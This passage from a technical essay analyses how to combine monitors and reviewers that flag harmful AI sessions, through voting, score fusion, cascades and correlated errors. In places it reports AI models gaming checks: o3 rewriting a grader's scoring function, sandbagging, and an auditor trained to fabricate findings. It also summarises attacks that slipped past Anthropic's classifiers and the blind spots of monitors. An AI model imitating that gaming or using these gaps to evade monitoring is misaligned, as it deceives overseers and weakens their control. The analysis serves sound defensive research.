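Here $s_i$ is the score from monitor $i$. High scores add to the total and low scores subtract from it. With the bell curves used earlier, where harmless scores average 0 and harmful ones average $\mu$, each term is $\mu s_i - \mu^2/2$. The best combined score for equally good monitors is therefore the sum of their scores.

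Engineers measure how well a score separates two groups by $d'$ ("d prime"), the distance between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. For one of the company's monitors, $d'$ is $\mu = 2.85$. Adding $n$ scores moves the harmful average to $n\mu$ and leaves the harmless average at 0. Variances of independent scores add, so the standard deviation of the sum is $\sqrt{n}$, and

$$d'_n = \frac{n\mu}{\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}\,\mu$$

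Summing the scores of four monitors doubles the separation $d'$, and summing ten raises it from 2.85 to 9.0. When monitors differ in quality, the best sum weights each score by that monitor's own $d'$, and the square of the combined $d'$ is the sum of the squares of the individual $d'$ values.

The table compares the rules on a small set of monitors, assuming that the monitors' scores are independent and follow bell curves. Each rule has its own thresholds, set so that it produces 500 false alarms a day.

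| Rule | Harmful sessions caught, of 10 |
|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 3.3 |
| Three monitors, any one fires | 5.4 |
| Three monitors, all fire | 7.9 |
| Three monitors, two fire | 8.2 |
| Three monitors, sum of scores | 9.5 |

Most of the gain over the any-alarm rule comes from requiring monitors to agree. Combining the monitors' scores instead of counting their votes removes nearly three quarters of the misses that remain under the two-of-three vote.

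### Weighting votes by reliability

Sometimes only the votes are available, for instance because a supplier's monitor reports just "alarm" or "no alarm". Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, solved this problem for networks of sensors used in surveillance and communications. Their rule is a likelihood ratio test on the votes themselves. A monitor that fires multiplies the odds of harm by $d_i/f_i$, and one that stays silent multiplies them by $(1-d_i)/(1-f_i)$. The system raises an alarm when

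$$\sum_{i\ \text{fired}} \log\frac{d_i}{f_i} + \sum_{i\ \text{silent}} \log\frac{1-d_i}{1-f_i} > \log c$$

The cut-off $c$ depends on the base rate and on how harmful false alarms and misses are. A monitor with the usual 70% detection rate but a false alarm rate of 0.01% would get about twice the weight of the others when it fires, because $\log 7{,}000$ is about twice $\log 70$.

When all monitors are equally reliable, the rule reduces to counting votes. In the company's case, an alarm multiplies the odds that a session is harmful by 70, and a silence multiplies them by 0.30. Those odds are about 1 to 1,240 for a session with exactly three votes, 1 to 5 with four, and 43 to 1 with five. Sessions with exactly three votes account for 112 of the 114 daily false alarms under the three-vote rule and add one harmful session every eleven days. A company with time for 500 reviews would still want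 to read them, since it would also have time for every session with more votes, and sessions with fewer votes are less likely to be harmful.

Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, showed that the votes of three or more sensors can outperform the most reliable sensor alone. When each sensor also sent one or more extra bits about the quality of its decision, the system did about as well as a central test on all the raw data. A little of the information that voting discards is evidently enough to recover most of the lost performance. A company that runs its own monitors already has their full scores, so it has little reason to discard any of that information.

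Chair and Varshney's rule needs every monitor's detection and false alarm rates. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* notes that these rates are often unknown in practice, and proposes estimating them by comparing each detector with the combined decision of all the others. But if the others share a blind spot, the comparison will count a correct alarm as a mistake.

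The rule also assumes independent votes. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends it with terms for the correlations within every pair, triple and larger group of monitors. Ten monitors require estimates of 1,013 correlations among harmless sessions and another 1,013 among harmful ones. A company that sees ten harmful sessions a day has too little data to estimate the second set.

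### Combined scores in use

Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a much simpler combination, a weighted average of the logits from a linear probe and a separate language model trained to classify the text of a conversation. Each logit is the logarithm of the odds that the classifier assigns to harm. If both classifiers were well calibrated and made independent errors, adding their logits would be the same as adding their log likelihood ratios, apart from a constant.

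The developers tested several pairs on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe and the text classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Pairing two text classifiers helped only modestly. The scores of the probe and the text classifier were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, which fits the theory. The results somewhat overstate the performance of all the pairs, because the developers tuned the weights on the same attacks they used for testing. However, equal weights did almost as well for the pair with the probe.

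The final weights for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the text classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. That would use the company's whole review budget, though Anthropic's system would refuse to answer a flagged query rather than send it for review. The trial does not show how many harmful queries the system missed. The text classifier reads only the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe has already found suspicious, so the system does not rely purely on a combined score.

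*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes an even simpler combination for detecting sabotage and lies. The method puts a probe on each of six layers, takes the difference between each probe's outputs for a false answer and the truthful one, and averages the six differences with equal weights. The researchers drop a layer if its probe's training loss shows that it barely learned anything, so they fit nothing to the test data. The final version kept all six layers.

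### A direct comparison of AND and OR

A small experiment from May 2026 combined an internal-state monitor with a hand-written rule in both ways. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and sentences such as "When Ruth and Omar went to the park, Omar gave a ball to", which the model should continue with "Ruth". Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a long list of features, only some of which are active at once. Some features were strongly active when a particular name was the right continuation, and each of these served as a monitor that fired when its feature passed a threshold. The hand-written rule found the name that occurred twice and chose the other one.

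| Monitor | False alarms, familiar sentences | False alarms, new places and objects | False alarms, reworded sentences | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder feature | 1% | 3% | 4% | 100% |
| Hand-written rule | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Both fire (AND) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Either fires (OR) | 1% | 3% | 4% | 100% |

Munigety credits the AND result to uncorrelated errors, but the rule made no errors to correlate. Because it never raised a false alarm, no combination that required it to fire could raise one either, and the rule did just as well alone. The task is also a narrow grammatical one with a definite right answer that a few lines of code can find, unlike judging whether someone intends harm.

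In a second, more informative test, Munigety made the rule fail at random on 5% of sentences and assumed that a business loses $50 for every missed error and $0.42 for every false alarm, with errors in 2% of cases. Requiring both monitors to agree now capped detection at 94%. The autoencoder feature alone, with a higher threshold, caught 99% of errors with essentially no false alarms and was the cheapest option. When errors rose to 20% of cases, the cheapest option was to raise an alarm if either monitor fired. Munigety also concludes that requiring agreement is best when misses are very expensive compared with false alarms, but the paper's cost formula implies the opposite, since requiring agreement misses more errors.

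### Checking heart alarms against other signals

Intensive care offers better evidence, because the signals come from separate sensors and real patients. Bedside monitors record the heart's electrical activity (the ECG) through electrodes on the skin. If an electrode comes loose, the ECG may look as if the heart has stopped. A blood pressure line or a clip-on pulse sensor would still show a regular pulse, so a program that compares the signals could cancel the alarm.

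*The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes a public competition to find such programs. The organisers collected 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening heart rhythms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe. Each record held five minutes of two ECG leads and at least one pulse or blood pressure signal. At least two experts examined each alarm, and the organisers kept only those on which a two-thirds majority agreed. Entrants got 750 records for training. The organisers held back the other 500 for testing, of which 343 were false alarms and 157 were true.

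The score counted a silenced true alarm as five errors:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100\,(TP+TN)}{TP+TN+FP+5\,FN}$$

$TP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true alarms a program kept and silenced, and $FP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of false alarms it kept and silenced. On the test set, a program that kept every alarm would have scored 31, and one that silenced every alarm would have scored 30.

Thirty-eight teams took part. Filip Plesinger and three colleagues won the real-time event with a score of 81.39. Their program silenced 88% of the false alarms and 8% of the true ones, including about a dozen for patients with real heart trouble. This raised the share of true alarms from 31% to about 78%. In a second event, programs could also use the 30 seconds of data after the alarm. The winner silenced 80% of false alarms and only 1% of true ones, so waiting for more evidence removed most of the danger of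 silencing a true alarm.

The organisers also tried combining the entries by majority vote. A vote of all 38 scored only 60.15, well below each of the ten best programs. A vote of the 13 best scored 84.26 in real time and 87.04 with the extra data, higher than any single program. Clifford and colleagues caution that they chose 13 by looking at test results, so the true advantage is probably smaller. In *False alarm reduction in critical care*, a 2016 editorial, they recommend weighting each voter by its accuracy and by the quality of the signal, so that weak programs can add information without outweighing the good ones.

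These results don't carry over directly to a language model. Nearly a third of the test alarms were true, compared with 7 in 10,007 for one of the company's monitors. A cross-check as good as Plesinger's would cut that monitor's false alarms to about 1,200 a day and keep 6.4 of the 7 true ones. That would be very useful, but it is still more than twice what the staff can review. The competition also used only alarms that had already sounded, so no entry could find an emergency that the bedside monitor had missed.

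### When one monitor is blind

Supporters of the any-alarm rule object that requiring agreement may let monitors that cannot detect a danger overrule one that can. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) gives an example from Wi-Fi networks, where several runs of a language model examined recorded traffic and voted on whether something was wrong. The majority missed 52 faults, each of which at least one run had found.

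The three-vote rule would catch far fewer harmful sessions if each of the company's ten monitors covered a different harm. It would catch 0.24% of them, or about one every six weeks, because at least two of the votes would have to come from monitors that fired by accident.

Designers of heart monitors dealt with a version of this problem by checking whether a signal was readable before using it. According to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review of the field, every method in the competition estimated signal quality in some way. But a stopped heart produces no pulse, and a program may mistake the flat signal for a broken sensor. The organisers' sample program, described in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (2015), therefore cancels a stopped-heart alarm only if the pulse or blood pressure signal is of high quality. One entry similarly kept alarms for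 fast heart rates when the pulse signal was too poor to check. Another did the reverse for most alarms and accepted an alarm as true only if the signals passed four quality checks. That entry still kept 95% of true alarms, so it isn't clear from the scores whether keeping or rejecting an alarm is safer when the signal is poor.

A quality check does not help when a signal is readable but shows no sign of the danger. This happens in ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, because the other signals can look nearly normal when the rate is not very high. Ventricular tachycardia was the hardest of the five alarms to judge. The best score entrants reported for it was 76.7, compared with 100 for extreme tachycardia.

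The likelihood ratio handles this case correctly, provided that the company models each harm separately. If a monitor is no more likely to fire on biological weapons sessions than on harmless ones, its $d$ and $f$ are equal for that harm. Its silence then multiplies the odds by exactly 1 and vetoes nothing. For ten specialists that each react to one harm, with a share $w_j$ of harmful sessions involving harm $j$, the full ratio is

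$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j\,\frac{p_{1,j}(s_j)}{p_{0,j}(s_j)}$$

For specialists, the best rule uses a weighted average of the individual ratios, without the logarithms. One very high ratio dominates an average, however low the other nine are, so this rule is practically the any-alarm rule with well-chosen thresholds. Under the same bell curves, it would catch hardly more than the 15% that the any-alarm rule catches with ten specialists and a limit of 500 false alarms a day. To do better, the company would need a group of several monitors for each harm. It could then add the log ratios within each group and raise an alarm when any group's total is high enough.

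## The case for passing flags through successive reviewers

The any-alarm rule catches nearly all of the company's ten harmful sessions a day, but it also flags about 95,600 harmless ones. Supporters of staged review would keep the rule but send each flagged session to a slower, more accurate reviewer, usually a language model that reads the whole conversation. People would see only the sessions that this reviewer also flags. Running such a reviewer on all traffic would be expensive, but here it would read less than a tenth of the traffic.

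The first stage also makes the reviewer's job easier. About one in 9,600 flagged sessions is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 across all traffic, so harm is roughly ten times as common in what the reviewer reads. Suppose the reviewer catches 95% of the harmful sessions it reads and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would then send people about 478 false alarms and 9.5 true ones a day, which the staff can just about handle. If the same reviewer read all million sessions, it would catch the same 9.5 harmful ones but send people 5,000 false alarms.

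In terms of odds, each stage multiplies the odds of harm by its own detection rate divided by its own false alarm rate:

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{d_1}{f_1}\times\frac{d_2}{f_2} = \frac{1}{99{,}999}\times 10.5\times 190 \approx \frac{1}{50}$$

A flag from the ten monitors multiplies the odds that a session is harmful by only 10.5, which is poor for a detector. The monitors are useful because they remove nine tenths of the harmless sessions and miss almost none of the harmful ones.

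| First stage | Sessions the reviewer reads | False alarms for people | Harmful sessions found, of 10 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 9.5 | 0.2% |
| One monitor | 10,007 | 50 | 6.7 | 12% |
| Ten monitors for the same harms, any fires | 95,600 | 478 | 9.5 | 1.9% |
| Ten monitors, one per harm, any fires | 95,600 | 478 | 6.9 | 1.4% |

The last row is the best argument for staged review. With a limit of 500 false alarms, ten specialists using the any-alarm rule alone need such high thresholds that they catch only 1.5 harmful sessions. If a reviewer checks their flags, they can keep their original thresholds, and the company finds 6.9.

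If all ten monitors can detect every harm, the three-vote rule looks even better: it catches 9.98 harmful sessions and raises 114 false alarms. But that result depends on all ten monitors making independent mistakes, while staged review needs one good reviewer whose mistakes differ from those of the first stage.

### When the stages make the same mistakes

A session reaches people only if the monitors flag it and the reviewer flags it too, so staged review is a kind of agreement rule. Its combined rates are

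$$D = d_1\,d_{2|1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad F = f_1\,f_{2|1}$$

where $d_{2|1}$ is the share of harmful sessions flagged by the first stage that the reviewer also flags, and $f_{2|1}$ is the same share for harmless sessions. These formulas are always exact. The table goes further and assumes that the reviewer's error rates are the same on flagged sessions as on any others.

That assumption is doubtful for harmless sessions. A reviewer that read all traffic with a 0.5% false alarm rate would flag 5,000 harmless sessions a day. In the worst case, all 5,000 are among the 95,600 that the monitors flag, because the same security engineers and toxicologists trigger both. People would then get 5,000 false alarms instead of 478. The first stage would save computation but wouldn't reduce the number of false alarms people have to check. The reviewer's false alarm rate on the sessions it read would be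 5.2%, though a test on ordinary traffic would have shown 0.5%.

Real detectors make more mistakes near the boundary between harmless and harmful, as Google's selected probe did on harmless cybersecurity questions. Language models may be less affected. In the Beam tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash hardly ever flagged such questions, though it also missed many harmful ones. A company should therefore measure its reviewer's false alarm rate on sessions the first stage has flagged.

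Shared mistakes on harmful sessions affect the total much less. Suppose a monitor catches 70% of harmful sessions and passes its flags to a reviewer that would catch 95%. If their misses are independent, the pair catches 66.5%. The pair catches 70% if the reviewer would miss only sessions the monitor has already missed, and 65% if the two never miss the same session. Overlap therefore helps a little, because the reviewer rejects fewer of the monitor's correct flags. But a blind spot common to both stages is hard to discover, because neither stage ever flags an example of it.

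A deliberate attacker is a bigger worry. An attacker has to evade every monitor in an any-alarm set, but only one stage of a staged review. The first stage is usually the weakest because it has to use little compute. Whether this matters in practice is partly an empirical question, which Anthropic has tested more thoroughly than any other group discussed here.

### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's 2025 defence against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons used one classifier on the user's prompt and another on the model's answer. Together they increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

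*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two kinds of attack that got past this pair. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a harmful question through harmless-looking computer code and ask the model to assemble them. An attacker could also have the model answer in riddles or refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. These attacks left the attacker with a less accurate model. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

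Anthropic replaced the pair with a single *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the question as the model writes. It resisted attacks better but cost 50% more than the old system, so Anthropic put a cheaper classifier in front of it. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

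In this version, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. The average compute per exchange was therefore about $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of what the second stage would use if it ran alone on every exchange. The first-stage classifier accounted for more than three quarters of that because it read every exchange.

Using a probe as the first stage avoids most of this compute. In the production version, a linear probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic. If the probe itself uses almost no compute, the average falls to 0.055 of a full second stage, about an eighth of 0.43. Anthropic reports the same eightfold reduction.

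Anthropic paid people to attack each version. The attackers tried to get answers to eight target questions, and Anthropic counted an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Cost (2025 design = 1) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
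|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 1 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 1.5 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 0.28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

The low-compute first stage did not noticeably increase the rate of successful attacks. However, two and five vulnerabilities are too few to establish that the rates are equal, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between the tests. The attackers also needed less time, averaging 33 hours for each high-risk vulnerability. Experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found attacks on the two-stage version that worked across all the questions.

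The production version had the lowest vulnerability rate and cost less than a twenty-fifth as much as the 2025 design. In more than 1,700 hours, no attacker got all eight answers in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. It refused 0.05% of traffic. Of every million queries, the probe would pass about 55,000 to the second stage, which would clear more than 99% of them and refuse about 500. The 2025 system would have refused 3,800 of the same million.

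Two design choices help explain these results. In the earlier two-stage version, Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks its own testers had collected, and accepted however many false alarms resulted. In the production version, the second stage uses a weighted average of the probe's score and the text classifier's, so a high probe score from the first stage still counts in the second.

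### Google's two thresholds

In Google's cascade, the probe can settle a case by itself in either direction. Kramár and colleagues gave it two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. If $s$ is the probe's score for a prompt, the outcome is

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{no alarm} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model decides} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{alarm} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

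The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the prompts for which the probe's result is uncertain. When Flash read about 8% of the prompts, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Error here is the same weighted measure as before, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. The cascade still had a lower error than Flash alone when it cost about a fiftieth as much, which means Flash read at most about 2% of the prompts. The error bars are wide, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

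Sending fewer prompts to the language model, Flash, gives better results because Flash misclassifies some prompts that the probe classifies correctly and with confidence. The cascade never sends those prompts to Flash. This can only work if the probe and Flash make different mistakes, and on these test sets they evidently did, at least some of the time.

The gain probably varies by type of attack. The selected probe missed many attacks that were spread over several turns or disguised as stories. Flash can catch such an attack only if the probe's score falls between the two thresholds. An attack disguised well enough to score below $\tau_1$ passes without Flash reviewing it.

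A language model has to read every token it receives, so long prompts cost the most to review. The rejected probe flagged most ordinary long prompts, so as the first stage of a cascade it would have sent those prompts to Flash.

The upper threshold would help the company with ten harmful sessions in a million very little. Under the bell curves used earlier, a single monitor's score has to reach about 5.5 before harm is as likely as not, and fewer than one harmful session in 200 scores that high. If the company set $\tau_2$ there, the monitor would raise a true alarm on its own about once every three weeks. Every other session worth flagging would have to go to the reviewer.

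### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI monitors its own agents with a longer chain of four layers, numbered from 0: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to the final output, aiming to step in before an incident escalates.

When several layers review flags in turn, none of them has to be very good at clearing harmless activity. Suppose each of four layers passes on 95% of the harmful sessions it receives and 10% of the harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent and ten of a million daily sessions are harmful, people would receive about 100 false alarms and 8.1 true ones a day. One of these layers alone would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day, too many for it to be usable.

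However, each layer loses some harmful sessions. Four layers that each keep 95% of them keep 81% overall, and a fifth would lower that to 77%. An extra layer can never raise detection, so it is worth adding only if it removes enough false alarms to justify the loss. Independence is also less plausible here than with two stages, because all four layers examine the same agent's activity and at least two of them probably rely on similar language models.

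OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red-teamers try to defeat it. Recorded incidents are the most realistic of these tests, but they include only incidents that somebody noticed. If every layer and every person missed some kind of misbehaviour, the records would omit it, and the system could score perfectly on them without detecting it. Audits of current traffic can correct for this if they include activity that no layer has flagged.

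### What machine reviewers leave for people

These calculations depend on how good the reviewer is, and the 95% detection rate and 0.5% false alarm rate were assumptions. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several language models as reviewers of AI agents' logs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had collected the logs, and its human reviewers had labelled some of them for misbehaviour. In one log, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to build a program that solves contest problems. It found that it shared a code library with the grader and rewrote the scoring function so that it would always pass.

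Every model that reviewed this log recognised the cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*. With thresholds that allowed 5% false alarms, the best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides what it can do. The sandbagging figure is less informative because most of those cases were artificial. Researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited the instruction out of its recorded reasoning.

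According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, and the auditors would produce 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That is a precision of 40%, much higher than the 1.9% that the company's staff would face after two stages.

The 40% depends on how common misbehaviour is. With 98% detection and 5% false alarms, reaching it requires a base rate of about 3%. Some misbehaviour is nearly that common. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of two kinds, overselling success and evading monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions. In those sessions, the same reviewer would catch about 169 of 172 severe cases of one kind and raise 421 false alarms. A team could check that many flags and would hardly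 need a first stage.

At the company's base rate, a reviewer like this would still send staff too many false alarms, even after the first stage. It would read 95,600 flagged sessions a day and pass on about 4,800 false alarms and 9.8 true ones. At five minutes each, the false alarms would take about 400 hours a day to check. That is 95% less than the almost 8,000 hours they would take without the reviewer, but staff have time for only about a tenth of the 400. Reading thousands of harmless sessions would also dull their attention. To bring the false alarms down to 500, the reviewer's false alarm rate on flagged sessions would have to fall to about 0.5%, a tenth of the false alarm rate at which Hall and Thompson measured detection.

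Hall and Thompson similarly find that the harder a reviewer tries to catch every real problem, the more false alarms people have to sort through. They think current models are unsuitable where nearly every case must be caught, but extremely useful for estimating how common a kind of misbehaviour is.

Reviewing alarms can also require costly computation. After a swarm of AI agents took part in a hack known as the Hugging Face incident, METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. It spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence. A person can't read a transcript that long in five minutes, so a company that monitors long-running agents could review far fewer than 500 alarms a day with the same staff.

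METR also had doubts about its machine reviewers. GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, the kind of mistake that makes two stages fail together. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 both refused to classify the logs when Hall and Thompson tried to use them as reviewers. A staged system needs a rule for refusals, because if they count as "no alarm", the most alarming sessions may go unread.

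Reviewers find it especially hard to distinguish cheating from honest failure, because in both cases the task is left undone and the report may claim it was finished. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports that a more capable model distinguishes them better. However, the paper's main criterion for success still allowed false alarms on up to 20% of honest failures, 40 times the rate in the company's example.

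Developers can train reviewers, but a reviewer rewarded for finding problems may invent them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Under their first reward schemes, it learned to fabricate alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results when a judge compared pairs of investigations and half of the training targets were harmless. They found the harmless targets necessary to keep false alarms low. The trained Haiku matched Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, on their overall measure. This is encouraging for staged review, because a smaller reviewer can read more flagged sessions with the same compute.

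Subtle sabotage is much harder to catch than ordinary cheating. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), AI auditors looked for 33 instances of sabotage in research projects. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each identified 17 of them at least partly, over two audits of each project. Three to six people also audited each project, and their pooled findings covered 17 as well. If the company used a reviewer like that at the second stage, it would miss about half of the harmful sessions that reached it, and passing more cases on to people would not clearly help. The study also concludes that the auditors' accuracy would be too low where sabotage is rarer.

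People and machines may still do better together. Anthropic audited three models that were saboteurs, and its automated auditor alone exposed only one. A human auditor then found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the automated auditor had scored highest for concerning behaviour. If people had seen only the models it reported as saboteurs, they would have missed the other two. This supports giving people a ranked list of transcripts and letting them read down it for as long as they have time.

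### When the first stage misses

The main objection to staged review is that reviewers can only discard flags, not add them. If the monitors miss a harmful session, no reviewer will see it.

An average detection rate can hide how much a first stage misses. *hacktrace* (2026) tested ways of detecting when coding agents take shortcuts, such as writing in the expected answer instead of solving the problem. At a 1% false alarm rate, a MultiMax probe, a design from Google's study, caught 92% of the shortcuts overall but only 71% where the agent could edit the tests that checked its work. If this probe were the first stage, even a perfect reviewer after it would never see the other 29% of the shortcuts in that group.

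Supporters of staged review reply that a first stage should have a much lower threshold than a monitor working alone. One of the company's monitors catches 70% of harmful sessions when it flags 1% of harmless ones. Under the bell curves, it would catch 94% if it flagged 10% of harmless ones. The reviewer would then read about 100,000 sessions and pass 8.9 of the ten harmful ones to people, along with about 500 false alarms. That is nearly as good as the 9.5 that all ten monitors find, and the estimate requires no assumption about how the monitors' mistakes coincide. It does assume that harmful sessions missed at the strict threshold usually score only slightly too low. A lower threshold would hardly help with a kind of attack that the monitor never learned to recognise, because such an attack may score no higher than ordinary traffic.

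Attackers can also search for such inputs. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The layered defence does benefit from the fact that serious misuse often takes many requests. If an attacker needs answers to eight questions, and a cascade has an independent 66.5% chance of catching each attempt, the attacker will get through all eight about once in 6,300 tries. But an attack that fools a probe once is likely to fool it again. Anthropic's testers were looking for a single method that works on every question, and the outside experts found some such methods against the two-stage version.

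A company can also have the reviewer read a random sample of the sessions no monitor flagged, mainly to estimate how many harmful ones the first stage misses. With one monitor per harm, a 5% sample would uncover a missed harmful session about every eight days. It would also add about 45,000 sessions to the reviewer's daily reading and 226 false alarms to the 478 people already receive. The company would therefore have to hire more staff or make its first stage stricter.

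## How far monitors make the same mistakes

Most of the encouraging figures for ten monitors depend on the monitors making mistakes independently. These include the three-vote rule's 114 false alarms a day and the any-alarm rule's 99.999% detection rate for harmful sessions. Shared mistakes hurt some rules far more than others, so the choice between the three views depends largely on how common shared mistakes are.

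### Two monitors

Take only the harmless sessions, or only the harmful ones, and suppose that one monitor is wrong on a share $p_1$ of them and another on a share $p_2$. Give each monitor a variable that equals 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. The *error correlation*, $\rho$, is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two variables. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the monitors are wrong on exactly the same sessions. Researchers call the share of sessions on which both are wrong the *double fault*, and it follows from the definition of correlation:

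$$P(\text{both}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is what correlation adds.

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.3 for two of the company's monitors. Each is wrong on 1% of harmless sessions, so both fire on $0.0001 + 0.3 \times 0.0099$, or 0.307%, of them. That is 3,070 sessions a day instead of the 100 expected if their mistakes were independent. Each misses 30% of harmful sessions, and both miss 15.3% instead of 9%. The same correlation multiplies shared false alarms by 31 and shared misses by only 1.7, because false alarms are rarer and would hardly ever coincide by chance.

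Overlap on harmless sessions slightly reduces false alarms under the any-alarm rule, from 19,900 to about 16,900 a day, but greatly increases them under a rule that requires both monitors to fire. Overlap on harmful sessions lowers the any-alarm rule's detection rate from 91% to 84.7% and raises the rate for the rule that requires both from 49% to 55.3%. A developer therefore needs a separate correlation for each kind of session, because a single figure for all traffic would describe the harmless sessions almost exclusively.

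The correlation can also be low when every false alarm from one monitor is shared by the other. Suppose one monitor flags 1% of harmless sessions and a stricter one flags 0.1%, all of which are also flagged by the first. Then $\rho$ is only 0.31. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* therefore also reports correlation as a fraction of the highest value that the two error rates allow.

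### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without talking to each other and the system takes the majority's output. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its flaps and slats, and the control system disconnected if they disagreed. A system built this way should be very reliable if its programs fail independently.

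Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 tests, they ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

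The programs came from two universities, but all the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Several students, for example, forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than one would predict by assuming independent failures, not that it is useless, and they had tested it on only one fairly small problem.

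Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the first tests. At least two of these 48 failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many computed the wrong circle around three points, and programs written by different agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

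Majority voting still helped by removing mistakes that only one program made, but it left those that several shared. The average program failed on 387 inputs, and the average group of three failed on 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of the single-program average. The worst group of three failed on 419 inputs.

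The explanation predates both experiments' publication. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on input $x$. If two programs come from that population at random, the chance that both fail on a random input is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

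The first term is the rate of joint failure expected if failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes failures coincide more often than that, even among programmers who never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected under independence.

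When inputs differ more in difficulty, voting can help far less than it would if programs failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails once in 5,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a vote of five programs would cut them by a factor of more than 100,000, but it cuts them by a factor of only about 100. On inputs that more than half of all programs get wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. For a set of monitors, a harmless session in which a security engineer analyses live malware may be such an input.

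### Ten monitors with correlated mistakes

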